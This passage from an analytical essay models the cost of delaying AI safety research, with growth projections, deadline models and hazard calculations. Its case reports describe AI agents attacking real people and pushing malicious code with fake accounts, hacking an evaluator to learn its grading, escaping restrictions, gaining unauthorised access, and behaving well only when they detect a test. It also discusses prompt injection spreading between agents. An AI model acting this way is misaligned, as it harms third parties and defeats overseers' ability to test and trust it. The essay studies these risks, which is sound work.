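Someone who is unsure of the growth rate should average the costs, not the growth rates. If the three rates are equally likely, the expected cost is about $5.1 billion. Putting the average growth factor, about 2.4, into the formula would give $2.2 billion. More than 90% of the $5.1 billion comes from the quadrupling case, so the estimate depends mostly on how likely that case is.

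### Growth that levels off

Very fast growth can't last. Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, a running list of findings from a research group that tracks AI trends, reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently been doubling about every month. At that rate, their use would grow by a factor of about 4,000 in another year.

The standard model of growth that slows down is the logistic curve, which is nearly exponential at first and then flattens towards a ceiling. If the ceiling is K times today's use, and r is the natural logarithm of the early growth factor, then

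**use after t years = today's use × K ÷ (1 + (K − 1) × e^(−rt)).**

Adding up the harm over the slip year, as before, gives

**cost of the slip = f × h₀ × (K ÷ r) × ln[(K − 1 + e^(r(T+1))) ÷ (K − 1 + e^(rT))].**

| Early growth | No ceiling ($ million) | Ceiling at 100 times today's use ($ million) | Ceiling at 10 times today's use ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 percent a year | 166 | 165 | 156 |
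| Doubling | 1,150 | 1,040 | 556 |
| Quadrupling | 13,800 | 5,610 | 930 |

The ceiling hardly matters when growth is slow, because use is still far below it after four years. When growth is fast, the ceiling can matter more than the growth rate, but it is hard to estimate from early data. If use is quadrupling each year towards a ceiling of 100 times today's level, it reaches 3.9 times today's level after one year, compared with 4 times if there is no ceiling. No existing statistics on AI use are accurate enough to detect the difference.

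The ceiling therefore has to come from an argument about what limits use. If 53 percent of the population already uses AI, as the Stanford figures suggest, the number of users cannot even double. The number of tasks is not limited by population in this way, because one person can run many agents at once, but agents need chips to run on. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, used projected shipments of memory chips to estimate how many agents the hardware made over the next two years could support. They estimated tens to hundreds of millions on today's most capable models, or billions on cheaper ones. This limit varies enormously with the choice of model, and the number of agents that could run may be far more than people have work for.

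### Which measure of use to project

The IEA points out that nobody has comprehensive statistics on how often or how intensively people use AI. The partial measures grow at very different rates. The best available market-wide figure for tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, comes from *The token gap*, a blog post by Umans AI, which has a commercial interest in the shortage the post describes. For agents, Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* combines chip sales with an index of how well the chips run AI models to estimate "agentic inference capacity", the amount of agent work that the world's chips could do.

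| Measure | Latest growth | Source | Problems it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active users | Threefold in a year | IEA | Harm to individual users, such as dangerous medical advice |
| Revenue | Fivefold in a year | IEA | None directly, but useful as a check |
| Tokens | About tenfold a year (7 to 30 times, depending on who measures) | Umans AI | Errors that occur at a steady rate per page of text |
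| Agentic inference capacity | 4.6 times in a year | Li | Prompt injection, until developers publish task counts |
| Computing power | 2.6 times in a year | Li | Hidden misalignment, in part |
| Data centre electricity | 17 percent in 2025 | IEA | Emissions and strain on power grids |

For prompt injection, the number of agent accounts is a poor proxy for the number of exposed tasks. OpenAI's coding agent Codex reached four million developers a week, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*, but some of them may give it one job a week and others hundreds. Agentic capacity is probably a better proxy, though it is likely to overstate the growth in tasks, because tasks are getting longer and each one uses more capacity.

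Token counts overstate it further, because a coding agent can use millions of tokens rereading its own company's software, where no outsider has planted anything. Evans, in *Ways to think about token pricing*, attributes the surge in demand in the first half of 2026 to software development alone. Demand can also grow faster than use. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, found that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them, and companies have started rationing. Scientific American reports that Anthropic made its subscribers' usage limits run out faster at peak hours and that OpenAI began closing its video platform Sora. While the shortage lasts, use can grow only as fast as supply. If tenfold growth did continue, the slip in the example would cost about $390 billion, but people would surely stop giving agents access to their money long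 before then.

Revenue has the opposite weakness, because falling prices can make it understate growth in use. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, says that the price of a given level of AI performance is dropping faster than the price of any other transformative technology in history. If the price of a given task halves while revenue grows fivefold, we can't tell from revenue alone whether people are buying ten times as many tasks or buying longer, more expensive ones.

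Electricity consumption is usually the worst measure of AI use, although it is the easiest to find. According to the IEA, the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, so use could multiply while consumption stayed flat. Agents and video generators can need hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per request as simple text, whereas replacing every ordinary internet search with a simple AI query would take less than 1 percent of the electricity that data centres already use. Total data-centre consumption also includes a lot of computing unrelated to AI. AI-focused data centres used 50 percent more electricity in 2025, and Enlit World reports that the IEA expects their consumption to triple by 2030, or grow about 25 percent a year. The 16 percent case is therefore best treated as a low one for prompt injection.

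For hidden misalignment, customer numbers leave out much of the exposure, because developers use their strongest systems in their own research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites one leading developer's accounts, which show that at least 73 percent of spending on computing went to uses other than serving paying customers. The leading developers' computing power has also grown faster than the world's. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, which matches the quadrupling case. The danger depends partly on the amount of computing, but also largely on when systems become capable enough to cause a catastrophe.

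### Why harm may not keep pace with use

The formula uses the growth factor of harm, which is the product of the growth factors of exposure, frequency and severity. Suppose use doubles every year but better defences make incidents 30 percent rarer per task each year. Harm then grows by a factor of 2 × 0.7 = 1.4 a year, and the slip in the example costs $326 million instead of $1.15 billion. Defences can improve faster than that for a while, as Anthropic's browser safeguards did.

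A shortage of attackers may also limit harm, depending on how they work. A criminal who emails chosen victims can write only so many emails, however many agents are in use. But if an instruction is hidden on a public web page, twice as many visits by agents mean twice as many chances that one will obey it. Even then, someone has to turn the stolen data or money into profit.

Users may learn to be more careful, but AI can improve faster than they learn. In a test by Epoch AI, US adults correctly identified images from early versions of the image generator Midjourney about 71 percent of the time. For images from models released since 2025, they were right 54 percent of the time, which is close to chance.

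A little evidence suggests that harm can lag behind AI's abilities. Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos surveyed US adults in June and September 2026 and found no detectable increase in cyber incidents since Anthropic launched its Claude Fable 5 model. But three months is a short time, and prompt injections are probably a tiny share of the incidents people report, so they could have doubled without noticeably changing the poll's results.

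Harm could also grow faster than use. People are giving agents access to more accounts, which raises the average loss. If use doubles and the average loss rises by half each year, harm triples each year, and the slip costs $4.9 billion. Longer tasks raise the frequency, because an agent that reads 100 web pages is about ten times as likely to encounter a hidden instruction as one that reads ten. Counting tasks alone would leave this out, so the estimator should either count pages or adjust the frequency.

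Connections between agents could have a larger effect. Suppose each agent that obeys a malicious instruction passes it on to 0.45 other agents on average. One successful attack then reaches about 1.8 agents, because 1 ÷ (1 − 0.45) is about 1.8. If the agents become twice as connected and the average rises to 0.9, the same attack reaches ten. If the average rises above 1, the attack can keep spreading until something stops it. Nobody has measured this average for real agents, and a projection based on past incidents would not show that it was approaching 1.

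The number of attackers may grow too. Google's count of malicious injections rose by 32 percent in about three months, a rate that would triple the count in a year. Epoch AI finds that open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities. An attacker who lacks skill or time can therefore expect fairly good help soon, without a developer's safeguards blocking it.

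For prompt injection, a reasonable starting range might be two- to fourfold growth in exposure each year, with separate guesses for frequency and severity. Those two factors are the hardest to predict, and a single growth rate taken from a chart of AI use would hide them.

### How past projections have done

Projections of data centre electricity use have held up well so far. In April 2025 the IEA projected that use would rise from 415 TWh in 2024 to about 945 TWh in 2030, according to Down To Earth's *Energy demand for data centres to double by 2030, AI biggest driver*. That is growth of nearly 15 percent a year, up from 12 percent over the previous five years. Data centres used 485 TWh in 2025. Use would have been 476 TWh if it had grown steadily towards the IEA's 2030 figure, and 465 TWh if it had kept growing at 12 percent. The IEA was right to expect faster growth, but one year is a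 weak test because the two forecasts differ by only 11 TWh. In its latest outlook, the IEA raised its 2030 projection by about 6 percent, to 1,000 TWh.

The IEA's forecasts for total electricity use can change by much more in absolute terms. Latitude Media reported that an earlier edition of the same outlook raised its base-case projection of world electricity demand by 6 percent in one year. That increase of 2,200 TWh was more than four times what all data centres used in 2025.

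Trends in computing power have been less stable. The computing power that chipmakers add each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, when ChatGPT had just set off a rush for Nvidia's new chips. Since 2024 it has grown about 2.5 times a year, according to Epoch AI. Extending the 2023 rate for two years would have predicted a 36-fold increase, while the later rate gives about sixfold. Growth may have slowed further since, but the apparent slowdown is not statistically significant and may only be a lull between generations of chips.

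Projections of even the total stock of AI computing power depend on the period used to estimate growth. Epoch AI estimates that the stock has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, but only 2.6-fold in the latest year. Over three years, the first rate gives a 36-fold increase and the second an 18-fold increase.

The IEA's forecasts probably succeeded partly because power lines and data centres are slow to build. Much of what will be running in two years is already under construction. But the number of agent tasks can multiply within months on existing hardware, and nobody can check the accuracy of past forecasts of it because nobody publishes a worldwide count.

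### What could break the trends

Money may run short first. The largest technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025, and the IEA expects that to rise by another 75 percent in 2026. Data centres now cost more than these companies can fund themselves, so growth depends on whether lenders and shareholders keep expecting a good return. If a crash kept AI use flat for one year before year 3, the slip in the example would cost $577 million in the doubling case, half the original figure, and about $3.5 billion in the quadrupling case, a quarter of the original.

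Physical shortages are already slowing data centre construction. *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026) shows waits of years for gas turbines, transformers and grid connections, and the IEA expects the shortage of memory for AI chips to last until at least the end of 2027. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) covers 93 large AI sites with a projected capacity of about 50 gigawatts and calls power grids the real bottleneck. Running constantly at full power, those sites would use about 438 TWh a year, nearly as much as all data centres used in 2025. If the energy needed per task keeps falling, delays to these sites would slow the growth of electricity consumption more than the growth of AI use.

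The leading developers also can't outgrow the rest of the world indefinitely. If a company had a tenth of the world's AI computing power and quadrupled it every year while the world total grew 2.6-fold a year, it would own all of it in a little over five years. Its growth would have to slow towards the world's rate long before then.

Deliberately slowing AI development could increase or decrease AI use. Gan quotes Anthropic's description of its computing power as "a single, fungible pool", so chips can move from research to customers. In Gan's scenario, research on stronger models takes 50 percent of a developer's computing power, safety research 5 percent and customers 45 percent. If the developer stopped research on stronger models and could use all of those chips to serve customers, the customers' share would rise to 95 percent. The pause could then double people's exposure to prompt injection,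 though Gan also considers that the freed chips might be unsuitable for serving customers.

If the extra computing power for safety research comes from customers instead, use falls. Gan's main comparisons limit customers' loss to 11.5 percent of the services they would otherwise receive during the period of rapid progress. If use fell by the same share but was otherwise quadrupling every year, growth would make up the difference in about a month.

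## When the main harm comes from future, more capable systems

Multiplying present harm by the growth in AI use works for prompt injection because today's agents already cause that harm. If a catastrophe requires abilities that no current system has, its present harm is zero, and multiplying by any growth rate still gives zero. To estimate the harm from hidden misalignment, we need to forecast when dangerous systems will arrive and how likely they are to cause a catastrophe if nobody has solved the problem.

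### What current systems can tell us

In October 2026, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment as of July. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with the claim as a best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because alignment training or safeguards had made them safe. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's report.

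Predictions of the risk from stronger systems depend heavily on why the current risk is low. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a model is badly misaligned, a 0.1 percent chance that a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe if nothing stopped it, and a 50 percent chance that safeguards fail. Multiplying these invented figures gives a risk of 0.01 percent. If a stronger model has a 50 percent chance of being capable enough and nothing else changes, the risk rises to 5 percent, 500 times as high. If the original risk had been low because misalignment was very unlikely, greater capability would matter much less, provided that the stronger model was just as well aligned. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its assessment's limitations that both capabilities and behaviour can change suddenly as models grow.

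The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, found more direct evidence of misalignment by accident. Its *Incident Report* (2026) says that its security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and discovered that AI agents in a hacking test had acted against real people and organisations without permission. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* counts 19 such actions by two models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the agent also used fake accounts to pressure the developer. AISI knew of no real-world harm.

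Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in nine of 43 test runs (21 percent), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). We shouldn't expect the same rate in ordinary use, because AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safety filters. Cyber Daily reports that a setup mistake also left the tasks without an apparent solution, which pushed the models towards more extreme methods. Still, AISI had believed that models with alignment training didn't need explicit instructions not to manipulate people, and the test showed that they did.

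In a later investigation, AISI replayed the scenario and told Mythos 5 that the target was a real, unrelated person. This didn't make attacks rarer, even though the model often called such an attack harmful when asked about it separately. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were in a test. AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the decrease.

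The two explanations lead to different predictions. Suppose one model attacks in 20 percent of test runs and its successor in 5 percent. If training has improved the successor's behaviour everywhere, its attack rate has fallen by three quarters. But if it recognises three quarters of the tests and behaves well only in those, it still attacks 20 percent of the time when it thinks the situation is real. METR had already warned in March 2026 that models' awareness of being tested might weaken the results of alignment tests.

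One of the main findings of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is that capabilities are also getting harder to measure. An assurance that depends on limited capabilities is therefore becoming weaker, both because models are becoming more capable and because testers are less able to tell how capable they are. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, adds that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even over months.

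The evidence indicates that current training doesn't reliably stop agents from acting against strangers to complete a task, and a more capable agent that behaved the same way could do more damage. But the AISI test doesn't measure the probability that a future system will cause a catastrophe. It also provides little evidence about hidden aims, since the agents' behaviour was visible in the records once somebody looked.

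### The deadline model

A simple model of the cost of delay uses two dates. A is the date when systems capable of causing the catastrophe come into use, and T is the solution date. If A comes first, the catastrophe happens with probability q and causes a loss of L. If T comes first, the remedy prevents the catastrophe.

Now delay the solution from T to T + 1. If A comes before T, the problem is open when the systems arrive in both histories, so the delay changes nothing. If A comes after T + 1, the remedy is ready in both. The delay matters only if A falls in the year between:

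**cost of a slip from T to T + 1 = P(A falls between T and T + 1) × q × L.**

This is the earlier harm-rate formula with expected harm in place of measured harm. If the remedy would prevent only a fraction f of the catastrophes, the correct result is f times as large.

The table uses invented probabilities for A of 5 percent in 2027, 10 percent in 2028, 20 percent in 2029, 30 percent in 2030, 20 percent in 2031, 10 percent in 2032 and 5 percent in 2033. The chance of catastrophe if the problem is still unsolved, q, is 10 percent. The table gives costs in percentage points of added risk, so it doesn't need a value for L.

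| Solution due at the start of | Chance that the systems arrive in the next year | Cost of a one-year slip (percentage points) | Risk of catastrophe if the solution is on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 5% | 0.5 | 0% |
| 2028 | 10% | 1 | 0.5% |
| 2030 | 30% | 3 | 3.5% |
| 2032 | 10% | 1 | 8.5% |
| 2034 | 0% | 0 | 10% |

Delay does the most harm when the solution is due around the time the dangerous systems are most likely to arrive. It does little harm if the solution will probably be years early, because there is time to spare, or years late, because people will already have faced the danger without it.

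The cost of delay can therefore be low even when the risk is very high. If the solution is due at the start of 2034, another year's delay would add nothing to the risk of catastrophe, which is already 10 percent. Bringing the solution forward by one year would reduce that risk by only 0.5 percentage points. Bringing it forward by a second, third and fourth year would remove another 1, 2 and 3 points, for a total of 6.5. Someone who looked only at the first year might wrongly conclude that the research wasn't worth speeding up.

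Uncertainty about the solution date usually lowers the peak cost of delay. If the solution is equally likely to come at the start of 2028, 2030 or 2032, the expected cost of a delay is the average of 1, 3 and 1 percentage points, or about 1.7.

That average assumes that the two dates are independent, which they probably aren't. Faster AI progress brings dangerous systems sooner, but it may also speed up safety research. In an extreme case, the solution would always be due at the start of the year in which the systems arrive. A one-year slip would then always make it late, and the cost of delay would be the full 10 percentage points, six times the estimate for independent dates. The cost depends on the gap between the dates, which can be predictable even when the dates themselves are uncertain.

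Delaying the dangerous systems also gives a solution more time to arrive before they do. Lifland reports on a proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a new frontier model to improve later ones. The AI Futures Project's modelling suggests that this would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. In the invented example with a solution due at the start of 2030, a four-month delay would move about a third of the arrivals in 2029 past that date and cut the risk by about 0.7 percentage points, if the solution date stayed the same.

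### If the danger continues

In the model so far, all the danger comes at A. That may be reasonable if the first capable system either causes a catastrophe soon or turns out to be safe. But the danger could continue after A, perhaps because developers keep training new systems or because a misaligned system waits for a better opportunity. A remedy that arrives after A would then still prevent harm.

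Suppose that, instead of a single 10 percent risk at A, there is a hazard rate of 4 percent a year from A until somebody solves the problem. With the same invented arrival dates, spread evenly over each year, a one-year delay adds 1.9 percentage points to the probability of catastrophe if the solution is due at the start of 2030. The added risk rises to about 3.4 points for a solution due at the start of 2034, where the original model gave zero. It then falls slowly, to 2.7 points in 2040, because the catastrophe is increasingly likely to have already happened.

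The choice between the two versions hardly matters if the solution comes early, but if it comes late, the choice can determine whether further safety research looks almost worthless or very valuable. Many real cases would combine the two, with an initial danger when capable systems arrive and a smaller one that lasts until the problem is solved.

### Two forecasts of capable AI

Two sets of forecasts from 2026 show how much the estimate depends on A. The first is the AI Futures Project's November *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, in which Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down substantially. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The update also gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform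 top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

The second comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. LEAP's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a survey conducted in April and May, with results published in June. The median expert put the chance of artificial general intelligence before 2100 at 80 percent. Assuming it arrives by then, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. The median among superforecasters, people with very good records in forecasting contests, was 2047.

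To compare the two forecasts, let A be the arrival of AI better than top experts in the first and of general intelligence in the second, and keep q at 10 percent. For the AI Futures Project, the table uses a 50 percent chance of arrival in 2027, the middle of the project's range, and an invented rule that half of the remaining probability falls in each later year. For LEAP, the chance of arrival by 2039 is 80 percent × 25 percent = 20 percent, or about 1.5 percent a year if spread evenly. The chance of arrival between 2039 and 2050 is another 20 percent, or about 1.8 percent a year.

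| Solution due at the start of | Cost of a one-year slip, AI Futures Project (percentage points) | Cost of a one-year slip, LEAP experts (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 5 | 0.15 |
| 2028 | 2.5 | 0.15 |
| 2030 | 0.63 | 0.15 |
| 2035 | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| 2045 | Almost 0 | 0.18 |

Shorter timelines don't always raise the cost of delay. The earlier forecast makes it more than 30 times as high for a solution due in 2027, but much lower for one due in 2035, which would almost certainly be too late even without the delay. If the danger continues at 4 percent a year, however, the 2035 figures become about 3.0 points for the AI Futures Project and 0.4 for LEAP, and the earlier forecast again gives the higher cost.

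Using the superforecasters' median changes the estimate little. Spreading their 40 percent chance evenly from mid-2026 to the end of 2047 gives about 1.9 percent a year, or 0.19 percentage points per year of delay.

The AI Futures Project's view of the solution date corresponds to the rows towards the bottom of the table. Lifland doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI's help, and thinks that making the risk very small would require many years of slowdown. If the solution is due in 2035, the one-off version of the model implies that gaining one year on either date would achieve almost nothing. People would have to close most of the gap between the two dates, which fits Lifland's preference for a long, internationally agreed slowdown.

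But even a small chance of an early solution can account for most of the estimate. If the solution has a 10 percent chance of being due at the start of 2028 and a 90 percent chance of being due in 2035, the expected cost of a slip is about 0.27 percentage points, and more than 90 percent of that comes from the early date. Research that could produce a solution soon may therefore be worth doing even if it probably won't succeed in time.

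### Different milestones

The two groups forecast different events. LEAP's definition requires a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of economically important tasks. The system must cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. The panel also forecast when most of its members would agree that such a system exists, which could be some time after it does.

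A system that a company used only internally would not meet LEAP's definition, however capable, but it could still be a superhuman researcher and dangerous. Lifland and colleagues worry that a misaligned AI researcher would build its own successors, in which case the critical date might come before AI can do most other jobs. A catastrophe might require less than either milestone, such as a very capable swarm of hacking agents, or more, such as control over factories and weapons. An estimator has to choose the capability that the particular catastrophe requires and adjust the forecast to fit.

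Differing definitions probably explain only a small part of the two-decade gap. The AI Futures Project's later milestone requires AI to outperform top experts, which is a higher standard of skill than LEAP's, yet the project forecasts a much earlier date. The groups mostly disagree about how quickly AI will improve.

More recent evidence favours the earlier dates. The LEAP survey ended before METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues calculate from METR's results that progress there is about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. The panel's experts also underestimated short-term progress. Their median forecast was that, by the end of 2026, AI would succeed 80 percent of the time on software tasks that take a person about 3.4 hours. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed in May.

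The AI Futures Project has both overestimated and underestimated the pace of AI progress. *AI 2027*, its 2025 scenario of very rapid progress, was too fast at first. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, and they later revised that figure to 75 percent. The group's more recent model was too slow. Even its most aggressive version, from August 2026, gave less than a 4 percent chance to the speed-up that METR's results implied three months later.

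Forecasts of when more capable systems will arrive can change quickly. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's human software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in one quarter. A cost-of-delay estimate based on such a forecast may need redoing every few months.

Outsiders also can't fully check the evidence behind the November update. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. METR would not be surprised if overall progress at Anthropic were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times its historical rate. I would give the earlier forecast more weight for decisions in the next year or two, but I wouldn't rule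 out the later one. As with uncertain growth rates, it is better to average the costs of delay under each forecast than to average the dates. Using a date halfway between the forecasts, around 2039, would leave out the high cost of delay if dangerous systems arrive in 2027.

### Will there be a warning first?

In the deadline model, people carry on as planned until the dangerous systems arrive. But weaker systems might cause smaller accidents first. Developers could then slow down and put many more people to work on the problem, and the research would probably be better because they would know more about what had gone wrong. If so, developers can avoid much of the expected loss later, and a year of delay now does less harm than the model implies.

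Companies responded to such warnings in 2026. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July to find out how an evaluation was grading them. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it would slow its model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to *X-Risk Weekly* (X-Risk Daily, 2026). Cotra notes that Anthropic also reported slowing some training to improve safety.

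A warning reduces the harm from delay only if it is clear and comes before the dangerous systems do, somebody notices it in time, and developers then do enough to prevent the catastrophe. If the probabilities of these steps are 80, 70 and 50 percent, each assuming the earlier ones happened, the chance of all three is 28 percent. A delay that would otherwise add 3 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe would then add about 2.2. The AI Futures Project's forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, so anyone using them for this estimate has to make the adjustment separately.

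The same incidents also show how slowly people can learn of a warning. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) write that OpenAI's agents first escaped their restrictions in May, that the company said nothing publicly until the end of July, and that outsiders learned only in August how serious the events had been. They are critical of the company and have long argued that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Still, even a two-month delay could matter if progress is very fast.

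Anthropic took longer, about seven months, to find one of its own incidents. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to another organisation's computers during a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company's first search, which covered about 141,000 records of tests, missed the relevant ones. Staff found them in August while preparing material for METR. A much wider search of about 481 million records then found no other incident as severe.

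People may also disagree about whether a warning has come. Anthropic has an early warning threshold for AI that automates research and development. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agrees that the company's models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold by that date, almost four months before the review came out.

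Hidden misalignment is especially likely to develop without reliable warning signs, because training against visible attacks may only teach models to avoid getting caught. Kapoor and Narayanan describe a common view in the AI safety community that alignment will become harder as agents learn to reason covertly. A few years without incidents could then mean either that the training has worked or that the models have become better at hiding their aims.

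Even a clear warning may come too late for the research to be finished in time. Suppose a serious accident happens a year before dangerous systems would arrive, and people take four months to discover and understand it, leaving eight months. If finishing the remedy and putting it into use would take another two years, developers would have to hold back the dangerous systems for at least 16 months. If the field had lost a year of necessary research before the accident, that minimum would be 28 months. By comparison, the delay Anthropic announced in November was for at least six weeks and applied to one training run.

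## Models that put a number on a month of safety research

In the deadline model, a remedy is useless unless it is ready in time. But safety research may make systems safer gradually, in which case unfinished work also helps and every lost month does some harm. Gan's 2026 model, which four related papers share, describes this gradual progress and puts a value on each month of research.

### State hazard, step hazard and safety knowledge

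The model covers the "takeoff period" between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months. The catastrophe in the model is an irreversible loss of human control over AI, and Gan counts the danger only until the period ends.

State hazard is the danger of keeping a system of a given capability in use. It adds up month by month because the system keeps getting new chances to act against its developers. Step hazard is the danger of advancing to a stronger system whose properties nobody knows yet. It depends on how far capability rises, not on how long the rise takes. If developers spread the same advance over twice as many months, they face state hazard for twice as long, but the step hazard stays the same.

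Safety research builds up knowledge, S, which lowers both:

**hazard rate = (state hazard + step hazard × pace of advance) × e^(−S).**

Adding 0.69 to S halves the hazard. Knowledge lasts, so research done in the first month lowers the hazard in every later month. The safety yield is the fraction of later hazard that a month of research removes.

### The value of a month's pause

Suppose a developer pauses AI development for a month while safety research continues, and then resumes exactly where it left off. The new knowledge reduces all the hazard that remains. In exchange, people spend an extra month with the current system in use. The steps to stronger systems come later but still have to be taken. So

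**value of a month = safety yield × hazard still ahead − hazard of standing still.**

The remaining hazard is the cumulative hazard between now and the end of the takeoff period. The hazard of staying with the current system is that system's state hazard, as reduced by existing knowledge.

Gan takes the inputs from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which proposes US regulations. "For the sake of example", the paper assumes that a full-speed takeoff has a 75 percent chance of ending in irreversible AI takeover and that a safety-case regime would lower this to about 40 percent. Under that regime, outside assessors would estimate each company's risk and the government would cap it. Gan treats the regime as a 12-month pause at the start, during which safety research continues at its usual rate and computing power does not grow.

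A 75 percent risk corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.386, and a 40 percent risk to 0.511. The year of waiting adds only about 0.018, because the first systems aren't very dangerous. To bring the total down to 0.511, a year of research must cut the remaining hazard from 1.386 to 0.493, or 36 percent of its original size. This is a yield of 8.3 percent a month, compounded.

The formula for the value of a month uses this as a continuous rate, 0.086. At the start, a pause removes 0.086 × 1.386 = 0.119 of cumulative hazard per month and adds 0.002, for a net reduction of 0.117 per month. The net reduction over a full month is slightly smaller, 0.112, because each day's research leaves less hazard for the next day's to remove. This lowers the risk from 75 to 72 percent.

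Gan's equations give the following values for pauses that start later.

| Start of pause (month) | Hazard still ahead | Saved by research, per month | Added by standing still, per month | Value of a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.39 | 0.119 | 0.002 | 0.117 |
| 12 | 1.23 | 0.106 | 0.018 | 0.088 |
| 15 | 1.05 | 0.090 | 0.051 | 0.039 |
| 15.9 | 0.94 | 0.081 | 0.081 | 0 |
| 17 | 0.66 | 0.057 | 0.183 | −0.126 |

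From month 15.9, pausing does more harm than good. There is still a lot of hazard ahead, but the system in use has become so dangerous that using it for another month adds more hazard than a month of research can remove.

All of these numbers follow from judgments, not measurements. The AI Futures Project says it is highly uncertain about the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment. If it had guessed 60 percent instead of 40 for the safety-case regime, the same method would give a yield of 3.6 percent a month, and a guess of 20 percent would give 14.5 percent.

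Treating the regime as a pause is also questionable. The AI Futures Project likes safety cases partly because, besides buying time, they would give companies a reason to withdraw a misaligned model, choose a safer but more expensive design, or monitor their systems more closely. If some of the fall from 75 to 40 percent comes from these measures, a month of research achieves less than 8.3 percent.

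### What a lost month costs

A pause delays AI while safety research continues. Estimating the cost of delay requires the reverse case, in which safety research stops for a month while AI development continues. The figures below come from applying Gan's formula to that case and are not Gan's own.

Without the first month's knowledge, nearly all the hazard is 1 ÷ (1 − 0.083) = 1.09 times as high, which raises the cumulative hazard from 1.386 to 1.511 and the risk from 75 to 77.9 percent. Many people think 75 percent is far too high. Gan cites a 25 percent estimate of AI takeover by 2100 from the forecasting group Samotsvety, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent. The table keeps the yield at 8.3 percent and changes only the starting risk.

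| Risk at full speed | Risk if the first month's safety research is lost | Increase (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 77.9% | 2.9 |
| 25% | 26.9% | 1.9 |
| 10% | 10.8% | 0.8 |

The yield matters about as much as the starting risk. If the starting risk is 75 percent, losing a month raises it to 76.3 percent with a yield of 3.6 percent a month, and to 80.2 percent with a yield of 14.5 percent.

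The column for hazard saved by research in the earlier table also shows roughly how much harm lost research does at later dates. The harm falls only from 0.119 to 0.090 by month 15, because about three quarters of the danger comes in the last three months. In month 17, losing research still does harm even though pausing AI would do more harm than good. Using the value of a pause to estimate the harm from delaying safety research would therefore give the wrong sign in that month.

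The increase in risk also depends on what stops. Gan assumes that half of all learning needs no dedicated computing power, because developers learn by studying the systems they already have in use. If a developer takes away only safety researchers' computing power for a month, the risk rises from 75 to about 76.5 percent, compared with 77.9 percent if all learning stops.

The other half of learning has diminishing returns to computing power. Doubling the share of computing power that goes to safety speeds up learning by only about 21 percent, so making up a lost month this way would take nearly five months. A month lost at the start could still be made up in time to avoid most of the harm, since only about 3 percent of the danger falls in the first six months, but there would be no time to make up a month lost near the end.

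### When it is better to learn later

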